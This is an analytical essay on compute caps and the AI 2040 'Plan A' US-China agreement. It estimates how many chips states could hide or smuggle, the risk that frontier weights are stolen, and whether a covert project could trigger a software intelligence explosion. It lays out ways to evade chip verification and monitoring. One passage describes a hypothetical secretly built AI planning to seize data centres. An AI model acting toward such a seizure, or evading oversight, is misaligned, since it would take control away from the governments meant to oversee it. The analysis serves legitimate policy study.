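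The state could also use the copies to develop a better model, and a cap would narrow its disadvantage in research compute. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed split, a company keeps about 5 per cent of its compute for private work on capabilities. For a company with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used in December 2025, that is 87,000 H100e, slightly less than the state's 100,000. The company would also learn from its safety research, which the AI Futures Project counts as worth another 5 per cent, but it would have to publish most of that research, so the state could learn from it too. American companies have more chips now than a year ago, which improves the comparison for them. Under the alternative rule, which allows research only with models at least nine months old, the company's own researchers could not use the stolen model until it was nine months old, while the state could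 use it straight away.

### Whether pacing helps or hurts

The AI Futures Project argues for pacing AI development at home partly because security is weak. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their defences before they build the most dangerous models, and the models available to steal in the meantime would be less capable.

Calero wants a slowdown to lengthen the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when preparation is most useful, but he concedes that lengthening it raises the chance that someone steals the weights. He thinks the delay could do more harm than good if society doesn't use the time well.

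An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose the chance of theft is 3 per cent a month today and better security halves it every six months.

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − first month's chance) × (1 − second month's chance) × …

If a company builds a dangerous model today, the chance that someone steals it is 24 per cent within a year and 29 per cent within two years. If the company first waits two years at a safer level, the chance of theft in the dangerous model's first year is under 2 per cent. A slowdown therefore reduces the risk of theft much more if it begins before the company builds the dangerous model, because a model that already exists is exposed to theft throughout the slowdown.

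Racing past the dangerous level wouldn't end that exposure, because a thief could still take the dangerous model, or a stronger one, from the company. Racing would make the stolen copy obsolete sooner, which matters to a government that cares most about its lead, but much less to one that fears what the model can do in anyone's hands.

The result depends on security improving. If the monthly chance of theft stayed at 3 per cent, the risk in the dangerous model's first year would be 31 per cent however long the company had waited. Halving the monthly chance every six months may be too optimistic, because attackers will also have better AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain a year at most by pacing alone, and a year from now is still short of the 2028 or 2029 target for SL5. A year might be enough to get well beyond SL3, and a state would then at least have to make a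 serious effort to steal the weights. An international agreement that lasted several years would make reaching SL5 more likely.

The form of the cap also affects the risk of theft. RAND notes that a model serving customers has to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A rule that pushes most compute into customer inference would therefore keep the deployed models exposed. This rule would do less harm if companies kept their strongest models off the market and in a few well-guarded places.

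Choussat and Khoja conclude instead that weak security makes racing less attractive. They consider it enormously hard to protect AI development from a state, and expect the secrets of any country that races ahead to leak until its rival has equally good algorithms. For the same reason, they think admitting Chinese inspectors to American laboratories would give away little that China couldn't get anyway. The argument is more convincing for research ideas than for weights. Inspectors can read code and work logs without access to the weights, and a company can guard one large file more closely than what its employees know.

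A cap would also change when a state wants to steal frontier weights. While models are improving quickly, the state has a reason to wait for a better one. Once a government announces a long halt, no better model is coming and security is about to improve, so the best time to steal is immediately. The companies would therefore need to strengthen their security before the announcement, because they can't recover a stolen copy afterwards.

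## The hidden 1.5 per cent in the AI 2040 plan

A state that expects an agreement has the same reason to hide chips early as to steal weights early, because both get harder once inspectors arrive. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most explicit attempt so far to estimate how much computing power a state could hide. The scenario sets out, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

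In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to develop dangerous AI, it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a burst of self-reinforcing progress that might give it a decisive advantage.

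### How the governments would trace the chips

The United States and China would start by taking joint control of new chips. They would order the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and post auditors to check. They would also locate all existing chips, then move almost all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The equipment to monitor what these data centres run is not ready. Alexander expects it to take one to two years, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of the hardware below $10 billion.

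Inspectors would find out how many existing chips were missing by subtraction.

missing chips = chips made − chips counted at inspected sites − chips proved destroyed

Chipmakers' production and customer records show how many chips were made and who bought them. Inspectors then trace the chips to a building and count them. The largest sites are easy to find without records, because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as entire power stations produce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. He called the figure for the rest "a bit uncertain".

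Finding the last few per cent depends on good records. Public estimates of the world's stock at the end of 2025 run from 19 million to 26 million H100e, a range about twenty times as wide as the 1.5 per cent that inspectors may miss. Only the makers' private records could establish the total precisely enough. Broken chips could also distort the count. If 2 per cent of the world's chips failed in a year and their owners threw them away, the count would be short by more than 1.5 per cent. Owners could also report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips.

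Customer records are little use if nobody knows who controls the customer. C4ADS found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts that passed through companies without credentials. It also describes a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed, some of whom may have ties to China. Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The chips that Nvidia had not catalogued at Megaspeed's sites come to 111,000 H100e, a third of 1.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

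Electricity data and satellite images are best at detecting a hidden project when its chips are in one place. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, 330,000 H100e would draw about 260 megawatts. Split into clusters of 100 H100e, the same chips would fill 3,300 sites, each drawing about 80 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of that size or smaller to be quite difficult to find. Most verification research has not focused on clusters this small. Baker, Heim and colleagues (2025), for example, limit their overview of the field to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

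Governments can make the search easier by keeping better records before a deal. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department keep track of sales of American chips, and that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

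### What the 98.5 per cent covers

Alexander first applies the 98.5 per cent figure to all existing chips, but later writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips under inspection. These claims differ greatly because China has about 10 per cent of the world's compute, so hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would mean hiding 15 per cent of its own.

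| Date | World stock, H100e | 1.5 per cent of the world's | 1.5 per cent of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 22 million | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| End of 2026 | 57 million | 860,000 | 86,000 |
| Start of 2029, in the plan | 200 million | 3 million | 300,000 |

The group's more detailed estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. On those assumptions, the group is 80 per cent confident that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5 per cent figure therefore looks pessimistic rather than central. With 200 million H100e in the world, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million, before it allowed for the chance that someone detects the project.

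The assumption that a government would have only one year to prepare may be too generous to the inspectors. The plan has been public since July 2026, so a government that took it seriously could begin hiding chips well before 2028. The standard of unambiguous evidence also leaves room for long disputes, like the one over Megaspeed.

Smuggled chips belong in the hidden share if inspectors can't find them, and the group's own example of a hidden project uses them. At the end of 2025, 1.5 per cent of the world's stock was 330,000 H100e, as the table shows. That was half of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, and about half of what xAI had. To trace the other 98.5 per cent, governments would have had to find half the smuggled chips and every other accelerator. The target gets easier as the world's stock grows. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year,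 the total would reach 2.1 million by the start of 2029, or about 1 per cent of the world's stock in the plan. Tracing 98.5 per cent is therefore more believable for 2029 than for an agreement signed today.

The estimate leaves out most consumer hardware. Kokotajlo says that inspectors would not have to track down laptops or the small servers of miscellaneous start-ups, because progress with so little compute would be very slow. Gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory might add up to 1.7 million H100e, or 3 per cent of the world's accelerators at the end of 2026. Counting them at full value would put the untraced share above 1.5 per cent even if no data-centre chips were hidden. Leaving them out makes sense for a state project, which would want fast chips in one place. But the 98.5 per cent is then a share of the chips that matter for AI development, not of all the hardware that can run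 a model.

### Whether the rest would take a decade

In one branch of the plan, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret AI project under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group worked out how much power the site would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast the research would go. The AI Futures Project gives this project about 500,000 H100e. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's stock in the scenario, a sixth of the 1.5 per cent that Alexander describes.

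A reader worked out from the branch that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would take so long when companies racing at full speed from 2030 would have needed only about one more year. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. Roughly half of the scenario's 200 million H100e goes to AI research, 200 times as much as the hidden project has.

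If progress were proportional to compute, the hidden project would take 200 years to do one year of full-speed work. The figure of 14 years implies instead that speed falls with roughly the square root of compute, since the square root of 200 is about 14. By the same rule, a project with the group's median of 1.5 million H100e would take about eight years, and one with 3 million, the full 1.5 per cent of the world's stock, would take about six. The delay would therefore be ten years or more only if the hidden stock were no larger than about 1 million H100e. That condition is met if China hides 1.5 per cent of its own chips, but not if it hides 1.5 per cent of the world's.

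This is a rough check on one example, and the group's model has more parts. But comparing the hidden project with all the world's research compute probably makes it look weaker than it is, because several companies would share the 100 million H100e and duplicate much of each other's work. If the largest company had a quarter of the total, the square-root rule would give the hidden project a delay of seven years relative to that company, rather than fourteen.

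The hidden compute is also larger relative to what companies have today than to the stock of 2029. In December 2025, 330,000 H100e was more than a third of what OpenAI used for research and development. With the mix of chips that smugglers brought into China, that much compute could run between 20,000 and 105,000 copies of a frontier model. A project that size would have been a serious competitor to the leading laboratories, and it is hard to see why it would have been ten years behind them. The ten-year lag depends on the last stage before an intelligence explosion needing far more compute than the companies have now. If it doesn't, growth in the legal stock reduces the hidden project's share of total compute but doesn't slow the project down.

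### What the decade assumes

The group assumes that the hidden project can't obtain the best models trained after the deal. Their weights would stay in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying them out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But the plan also makes the models available for use around the world, so the project could distil them. The reader who calculated the 2044 date wondered why the project would start from older AI when better systems were in ordinary use. If it could start from a good copy of one, it might need much less than the fourteen years.

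It would also have access to most new research, because the plan requires companies to publish their training methods. The AI Futures Project accepts this and tries to limit the damage by getting most progress from additional chips, which are harder to copy than ideas. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as huge libraries of training tasks and software fitted to particular hardware. Publication should also discourage research, since competitors benefit at once. But one author has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation rather than transparency.

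Chip failures would help the inspectors. Another reader wrote that most GPUs break after about five years of use and did not recall the group's supplement on covert projects addressing this. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, 500,000 H100e would shrink to 54,000 in ten years. If only a twentieth failed each year, about 300,000 would be left. A covert project could keep spares or run its chips more gently, but either would reduce its computing power in the early years. If the group's model leaves out failures, that omission makes its estimate of a decade too short.

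New chips could replace those that fail in the hidden project. The plan assumes that auditors in the factories see where every new chip goes, while legal production keeps growing fast. If the world added 200 million H100e in a year and 0.1 per cent reached the hidden project, the project would gain 200,000 H100e, twice what it would lose in its first year if a fifth of its chips failed. Auditors therefore have to account for well over 98.5 per cent of new chips, though watching a few factories should be easier than tracing old sales.

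All these calculations assume that nobody discovers the project. The group thinks discovery is very likely, and in the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring make both governments very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. A passage from the plan, quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, puts the chance that the project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough below 10 per cent. A 15 per cent chance of discovery each year would be enough for that, because the project would then have only about a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden for fourteen years.

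### Seizing or misusing the legal stock

A hidden project may not have to do all the work on its own chips. One reader suggested that a secretly built AI, once it was smarter than any other, could plan how to seize a few per cent of the legal data centres and combine them with the robots and drones of a booming economy. Three per cent of 200 million H100e is 6 million, twelve times what the project under the power station has. The project would then only have to run until it could carry out a successful seizure, which could take much less than a decade.

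The plan's defence is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. New Chinese chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the United States, and American chips would likewise need codes from China. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach the sites without attacking its home territory. A reader objected that Mongolia's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts. The group answered that new power stations would be built along with the data centres.

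These measures cover only data centres built after the deal. If China had 10 per cent of the scenario's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, it would keep about 20 million that predate the deal, forty times the hidden project's stock. It could expel the inspectors and use all of these chips. Everyone would notice, but that alone would not stop China from using them.

The threat to destroy compute is also weaker than a nuclear threat, as Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo in the 80,000 Hours interview. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, so it might tolerate a violation instead. Kokotajlo accepted that a country could call the others' bluff if it thought the outcome would probably be fine. He wants a country that destroys compute to suffer serious losses itself, so that no country does it over a dispute such as a tariff.

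Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, would stop data centre construction but let algorithms improve. If the agreement then collapsed, the racers would have far fewer chips. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Davidson's version seems worse against a hidden project, because the project would get the better algorithms and its share of the world's chips would stop shrinking.

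Cheating could also happen on chips that inspectors have found. Under the plan, research clusters publish their activity, but data centres that serve customers keep their users' work private. The plan concedes in a footnote that a cheat could hide research in the channels that inspectors monitor. It sets a standard of 99.99 per cent confidence that 99.9 per cent of compute is verified, but one reader found no comparable figure for concealed work. If 1 per cent of the traced chips did disguised research in 2029, that would be about 2 million H100e, or four times the hidden project. This may be the larger gap for an inference cap, because the 98.5 per cent measures only whether governments know where the chips are.

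### Research that needs fewer chips

Better methods would make any hidden chips more useful. Alexander warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Some of the plan's readers think researchers will probably find and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm before then.

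Suppose regulation slowed the growth of software efficiency from Forethought's estimate of one doubling every six months to one every two years. After ten years, each chip would still do 32 times as much work. Even if failures had cut the hidden project to 54,000 H100e, it could match the output of 1.7 million H100e using the methods of the year it started.

Kokotajlo replies that anyone who fears a small hidden project should fear the large companies more. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence within two years, companies with many times more chips would need only months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous. This is a good argument for making some agreement, but it gives no reason to think that this one would hold if so few chips were enough.

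The case for Plan A is stronger when the alternative is a complete halt to AI development. Under Plan A, the open projects continue their work and can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a possible hidden project. They couldn't stay ahead just by going as fast as possible, because the hidden project would copy much of what they learned. Under a complete halt, the AI Futures Project worries that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs might improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold over a decade and eventually overtake everyone.

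The group's role-playing exercises have produced something like this contest. In three or four of about 100 games, most countries shut down their data centres while the United States or China secretly carried on with a small stock of smuggled chips. The players ran out of time before a winner was clear. The games suggest that people who think about the problem expect governments to cheat, but the games don't test how fast a hidden project would progress.

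### The chance that the deal ends first

The AI 2040 plan puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at 48 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The ten-year figure is nearly five times the plan's upper limit for the hidden project's chance of success. On these estimates, the chips that inspectors have found are a greater worry than the ones they haven't, because a collapse would free the whole legal stock for an unrestricted race. Alexander makes a similar point with the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

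Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. Individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and 80,000 Hours reports 5 to 20 per cent for the plan or something like it. Low odds of adoption don't make the estimates about chips wrong, but they make it unlikely that anyone will test them.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains at length how governments would make all use of compute visible, but has no procedures for deciding what to allow. Inspectors might find every chip and still have no agreed limit to enforce. Kokotajlo expects each country to regulate its own companies and put ordinary diplomatic pressure on the others, with the destruction of compute as a last resort. He says his greatest concern, ahead of hidden projects, is that regulators will approve something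 dangerous.

The deal would benefit China by slowing American progress, whether China complied or cheated. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog therefore doubts that a low chance of success would deter China from starting a hidden project, since China would still benefit if the project failed. But because China would get the same slowdown by complying, a hidden project would add only a small chance of a decisive lead and a much larger chance of being caught. Whether Beijing would accept that risk depends on how it expects Washington to respond. Under the plan, the harshest penalty is for violations so frightening that a government would wreck its own economy to stop them.

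## Whether hidden capacity could sustain a software explosion

The six kinds of capacity that may escape a cap differ greatly in how many chips a single actor controls. Private graphics cards might together have more computing power than a secret state project, but only the state can use all its chips on one problem.

| Capacity | Chips, H100e | Best available model | Most under one actor | Who can see it |
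|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters too small to register | 16 each; perhaps 1.7 million in gaming cards with enough memory | Open-weight | 16 | Owner and seller |
| Open-weight models | Whatever the user owns or rents | Three to eight months behind the frontier | From one server to a data centre | The host or cloud company, if there is one |
| Smuggled accelerators in China | 660,000 at the end of 2025 | Open-weight, or a Chinese company's private model | Usually a few hundred, possibly 29,000 | Buyers, possibly Beijing |
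| Countries outside the cap | 9 to 16 million at the end of 2026 | Open-weight, or local developers' private models | About 2.6 million, if China pooled its legal stock | The host government, often everyone |
| Stolen frontier weights | 100,000 in the example | A frontier model that ages after the theft | All of it | The state, possibly foreign spies |
| A deliberately hidden project | 500,000 in AI 2040 | The state's best model before the deal, or a distilled one | All of it | The state that hides it |

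To set off a software explosion, an operator of hidden capacity needs a model that can do AI research, enough chips, and a way to coordinate them. The research also has to produce gains quickly enough for progress to compound, and the operator has to finish before anyone intervenes.

### A model that can do the research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI must help research before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, each extra point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

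threshold = 1 ÷ (return to research × index points gained per unit of log efficiency) = 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate how much AI helps now from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent for each of the 16 index points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, though the effect was getting stronger.

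That conclusion depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. The same paper lists estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If the 10-fold figure is right and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by the survey. It would be unwise to design a cap that assumes the threshold is still far off. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

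If the leading companies cross the threshold before a cap takes effect, an operator who relies on downloads could get an open-weight model with the same ability within three to eight months. If the cap stops the companies before they reach it, a hidden project has to do the remaining research itself.

### What fewer chips change

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback loop with a simple example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into 8 months. Progress keeps slowing if each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last,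 because the doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

With a quarter of the chips, the project starts with the equivalent of a quarter of a researcher. In the accelerating version, the doublings take 8 months, 6 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the whole series fits into 32 months. In the other version, progress still fades, but more slowly.

Economists write the same idea as an equation. Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort.

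growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of software progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips do proportionally more research.

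R = chips × A

growth rate of A = constant × chips^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. Having fewer chips lowers the growth rate by the same factor at every stage, which affects how long progress takes but not whether it accelerates. A project with a fraction f of another project's chips needs f^(−λ) times as long to make the same progress from the same starting point. With 1.5 per cent of the chips, it needs about 8 times as long if λ is 0.5 and 67 times as long if λ is 1.

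Nobody has a good measurement of λ on its own. The AI Futures Project's figure of about fourteen years for a hidden project implies a λ of roughly 0.5. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, assumes 0.7 when going from 800 to 4,000 researchers but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000, because a very large workforce duplicates more work. At 0.3, a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need only 3.5 times as long. But although a lower λ helps a small project keep up, it also makes an explosion less likely for any given β.

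### The right yardstick

The estimate of f should compare the hidden project with a leading laboratory, because rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. The world total would be a fair comparison only if all the companies shared their results, as the AI 2040 plan would partly require, and then the hidden project could read them too.

The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. At the end of 2025, 1.5 per cent of the world's stock was 330,000 H100e, while OpenAI used about 870,000 for research and development. Measured against OpenAI's research and development compute rather than the world's stock, f is 0.38 instead of 0.015, and the hidden project needs 1.6 to 2.6 times as long instead of 8 to 67.

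| Stock under one actor | H100e | Time needed if λ = 0.5 | Time needed if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unregistered cluster | 16 | 230 times as long | 54,000 times |
| Typical order of smuggled chips | 300 | 54 times | 2,900 times |
| Servers allegedly smuggled in three weeks of 2025 | 29,000 | 5.5 times | 30 times |
| State with stolen weights | 100,000 | 2.9 times | 8.7 times |
| 1.5 per cent of the world's 2025 stock | 330,000 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

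These comparisons use OpenAI's compute from a year ago. If its research compute has since grown 2.6-fold, as the world's stock has, it is now about 2.3 million H100e, and the times in the table rise by a factor of 1.6 or 2.6. China's legal stock would still be slightly larger than OpenAI's research compute if the government pooled it.

The table compares the time a project would take with the time an uncapped laboratory would take. Whether the project would finish first depends on how it compares with a laboratory that obeys the cap and might have only 87,000 H100e left for private capabilities work.

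Automation could also make up for a shortage of chips. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of them to run 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the world's best and 50 times as fast as a person. The essay's estimate, a guess based on intuition, is that algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast there as at a company with the same chips and 4,000 human staff. A hidden project automated in the same way but with 500,000 H100s would have a twentieth of the chips. By the f^(−λ) rule, it would progress between 1 and 4.5 times as fast as the human-staffed company. If the guess is roughly right, a project much smaller than an automated laboratory could still outpace the laboratories of a few years ago.

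### Whether the gains compound

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this kind of growth model to inference compute, the resource that an inference cap limits. In this model, the stock of chips also affects the speed of progress, but the conditions for an explosion do not depend on it. Those conditions are that efficiency, meaning the research AI can do per unit of compute, grows fast enough and that AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. In 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet.

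efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are natural logarithms, equivalent to a 2.5-fold rise in efficiency and a 2.4-fold rise in staff each year. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that an explosion requires. The 95 per cent interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent figure as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the spread of published estimates more than knowledge of how research works.

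Better data on efficiency growth would help most in judging whether hidden capacity could sustain a software explosion. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The estimates behind these figures differ more than tenfold. One, based on the prices of open-weight models, is that inference efficiency grows 3.22-fold a year. Another, which counts only the training improvements that work equally well at every scale, is about 9 per cent a year.

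Forethought starts from a more optimistic range of 1 to 4 for the returns to software research. It cuts this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of hardware stops growing, because past software progress may have depended on increasing computing power for experiments. A hidden project's stock of hardware would not grow either, and some of its chips would fail.

A hidden project also lacks two advantages of an open company, revenue and a large staff. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips, which help produce still better models. A secret project has no customers, and buying more chips could expose it. Its small staff also matters because, as long as AI can't do some research tasks, the pace of research depends on the humans who do them. In Tadepalli's growth model, research has a ceiling proportional to the number of human researchers,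 even with unlimited compute. A project with 50 trusted staff would have a ceiling one-fortieth as high as that of a company with 2,000. This disadvantage would disappear only if AI could do every task, a case the growth model excludes.

Acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at improving software whose performance is easy to check, such as the code that runs models efficiently. If chips already run at half their possible speed, this work can at most double their speed. After that, the "growth spurt" ends because progress depends on parts that AI improves less, such as a model's basic design.

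A hidden project could improve its software a great deal even if progress fizzled. In an example from Forethought, software first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, then take about 300 days. A state with 100,000 H100e would need 2.4 years for the same five doublings if λ is 0.5, or a little over seven years if λ is 1. That would not be an explosion, but it would still worry a government that feared what the improved model could do.

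### When experiments hold back research

The simple growth model assumes that more thinking always produces more progress. Critics of the explosion theory argue that the need for experiments limits progress. Researchers can plan experiments better for a while, but once the chips are running the best possible ones, adding researchers doesn't help. Progress should then slow, because each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

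In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson states a precise version of this objection and then argues against it. The objection uses a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery.

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, the project's speed has a limit no matter how much thinking it adds.

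ceiling = compute × 2^(−1/ρ)

For a company whose compute and thinking both start at 1, the ceiling is 32 times the original speed if ρ is −0.2, and about 6 times if it is −0.4. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to about −0.4, to argue that an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

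The ceiling is proportional to compute, so a hidden project has a much lower one. The table applies the formula to two of the stocks above, taking the leading laboratory's original speed as 1.

| ρ | Ceiling for the leading laboratory | With 330,000 H100e | With 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 390 | 120 |

If ρ is −0.4, the state with 100,000 H100e could never match the laboratory's speed before automation, even with an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers. If ρ is −0.1, the ceiling on speed hardly matters for either the state or the laboratory.

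Davidson gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while an explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over long periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of, and fast AI researchers might do this within weeks.

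Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the amount of thinking. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson points out that these became scarcer over the past decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

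His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect early in an explosion but could stop it later. He puts the chance of an explosion despite bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, so a slower or smaller acceleration could be more likely.

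### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute from the behaviour of AI companies. The elasticity is above 1 if thinking can replace compute without a ceiling and below 1 if it can't. If the price of compute falls relative to wages and companies respond by using far more compute per employee, workers and compute are probably good substitutes. The study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

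The first estimate, which counts all research compute equally, is 2.58, and at that value compute would not rule out an explosion. The second, which counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, is −0.10. Negative values make no sense in theory, but this one does not differ statistically from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

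The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 took only a tenth of its research compute. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, it would distort both results. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

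Experiment size matters more for a hidden project than for a large company. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns, on evidence it describes as shaky, that some innovations work only at large scale, so fast software progress may require ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, in which T is training compute.

capability = T × (A or T, whichever is smaller)

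Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T², so a project with a tenth of the training compute would stop at a hundredth of the capability. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they were building large models. If so, a project with fewer chips could look for algorithms that suit small models.

In a discussion below *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, its author suggests something similar. AI researchers could aim for a final model with about a thousandth of the training compute and run many experiments near that size. The author estimates that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which seems bearable if research has become many times faster. Another commenter doubts that small models can teach researchers enough. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2,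 from 2019, might never have led to today's reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to show whether the methods worked.

### Limits on working in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to another assumption of the growth model, that enough researchers can make progress at any speed. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and learn from the results before trying further changes. AI experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, and a million researchers are useful only if they can divide the work without repeating it.

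Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research a project can use at once, which rises as tools for coordination improve. If the limit rises as fast as research effort, the usual conclusion holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only as fast as technology, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Nobody knows which case applies, though AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs directly.

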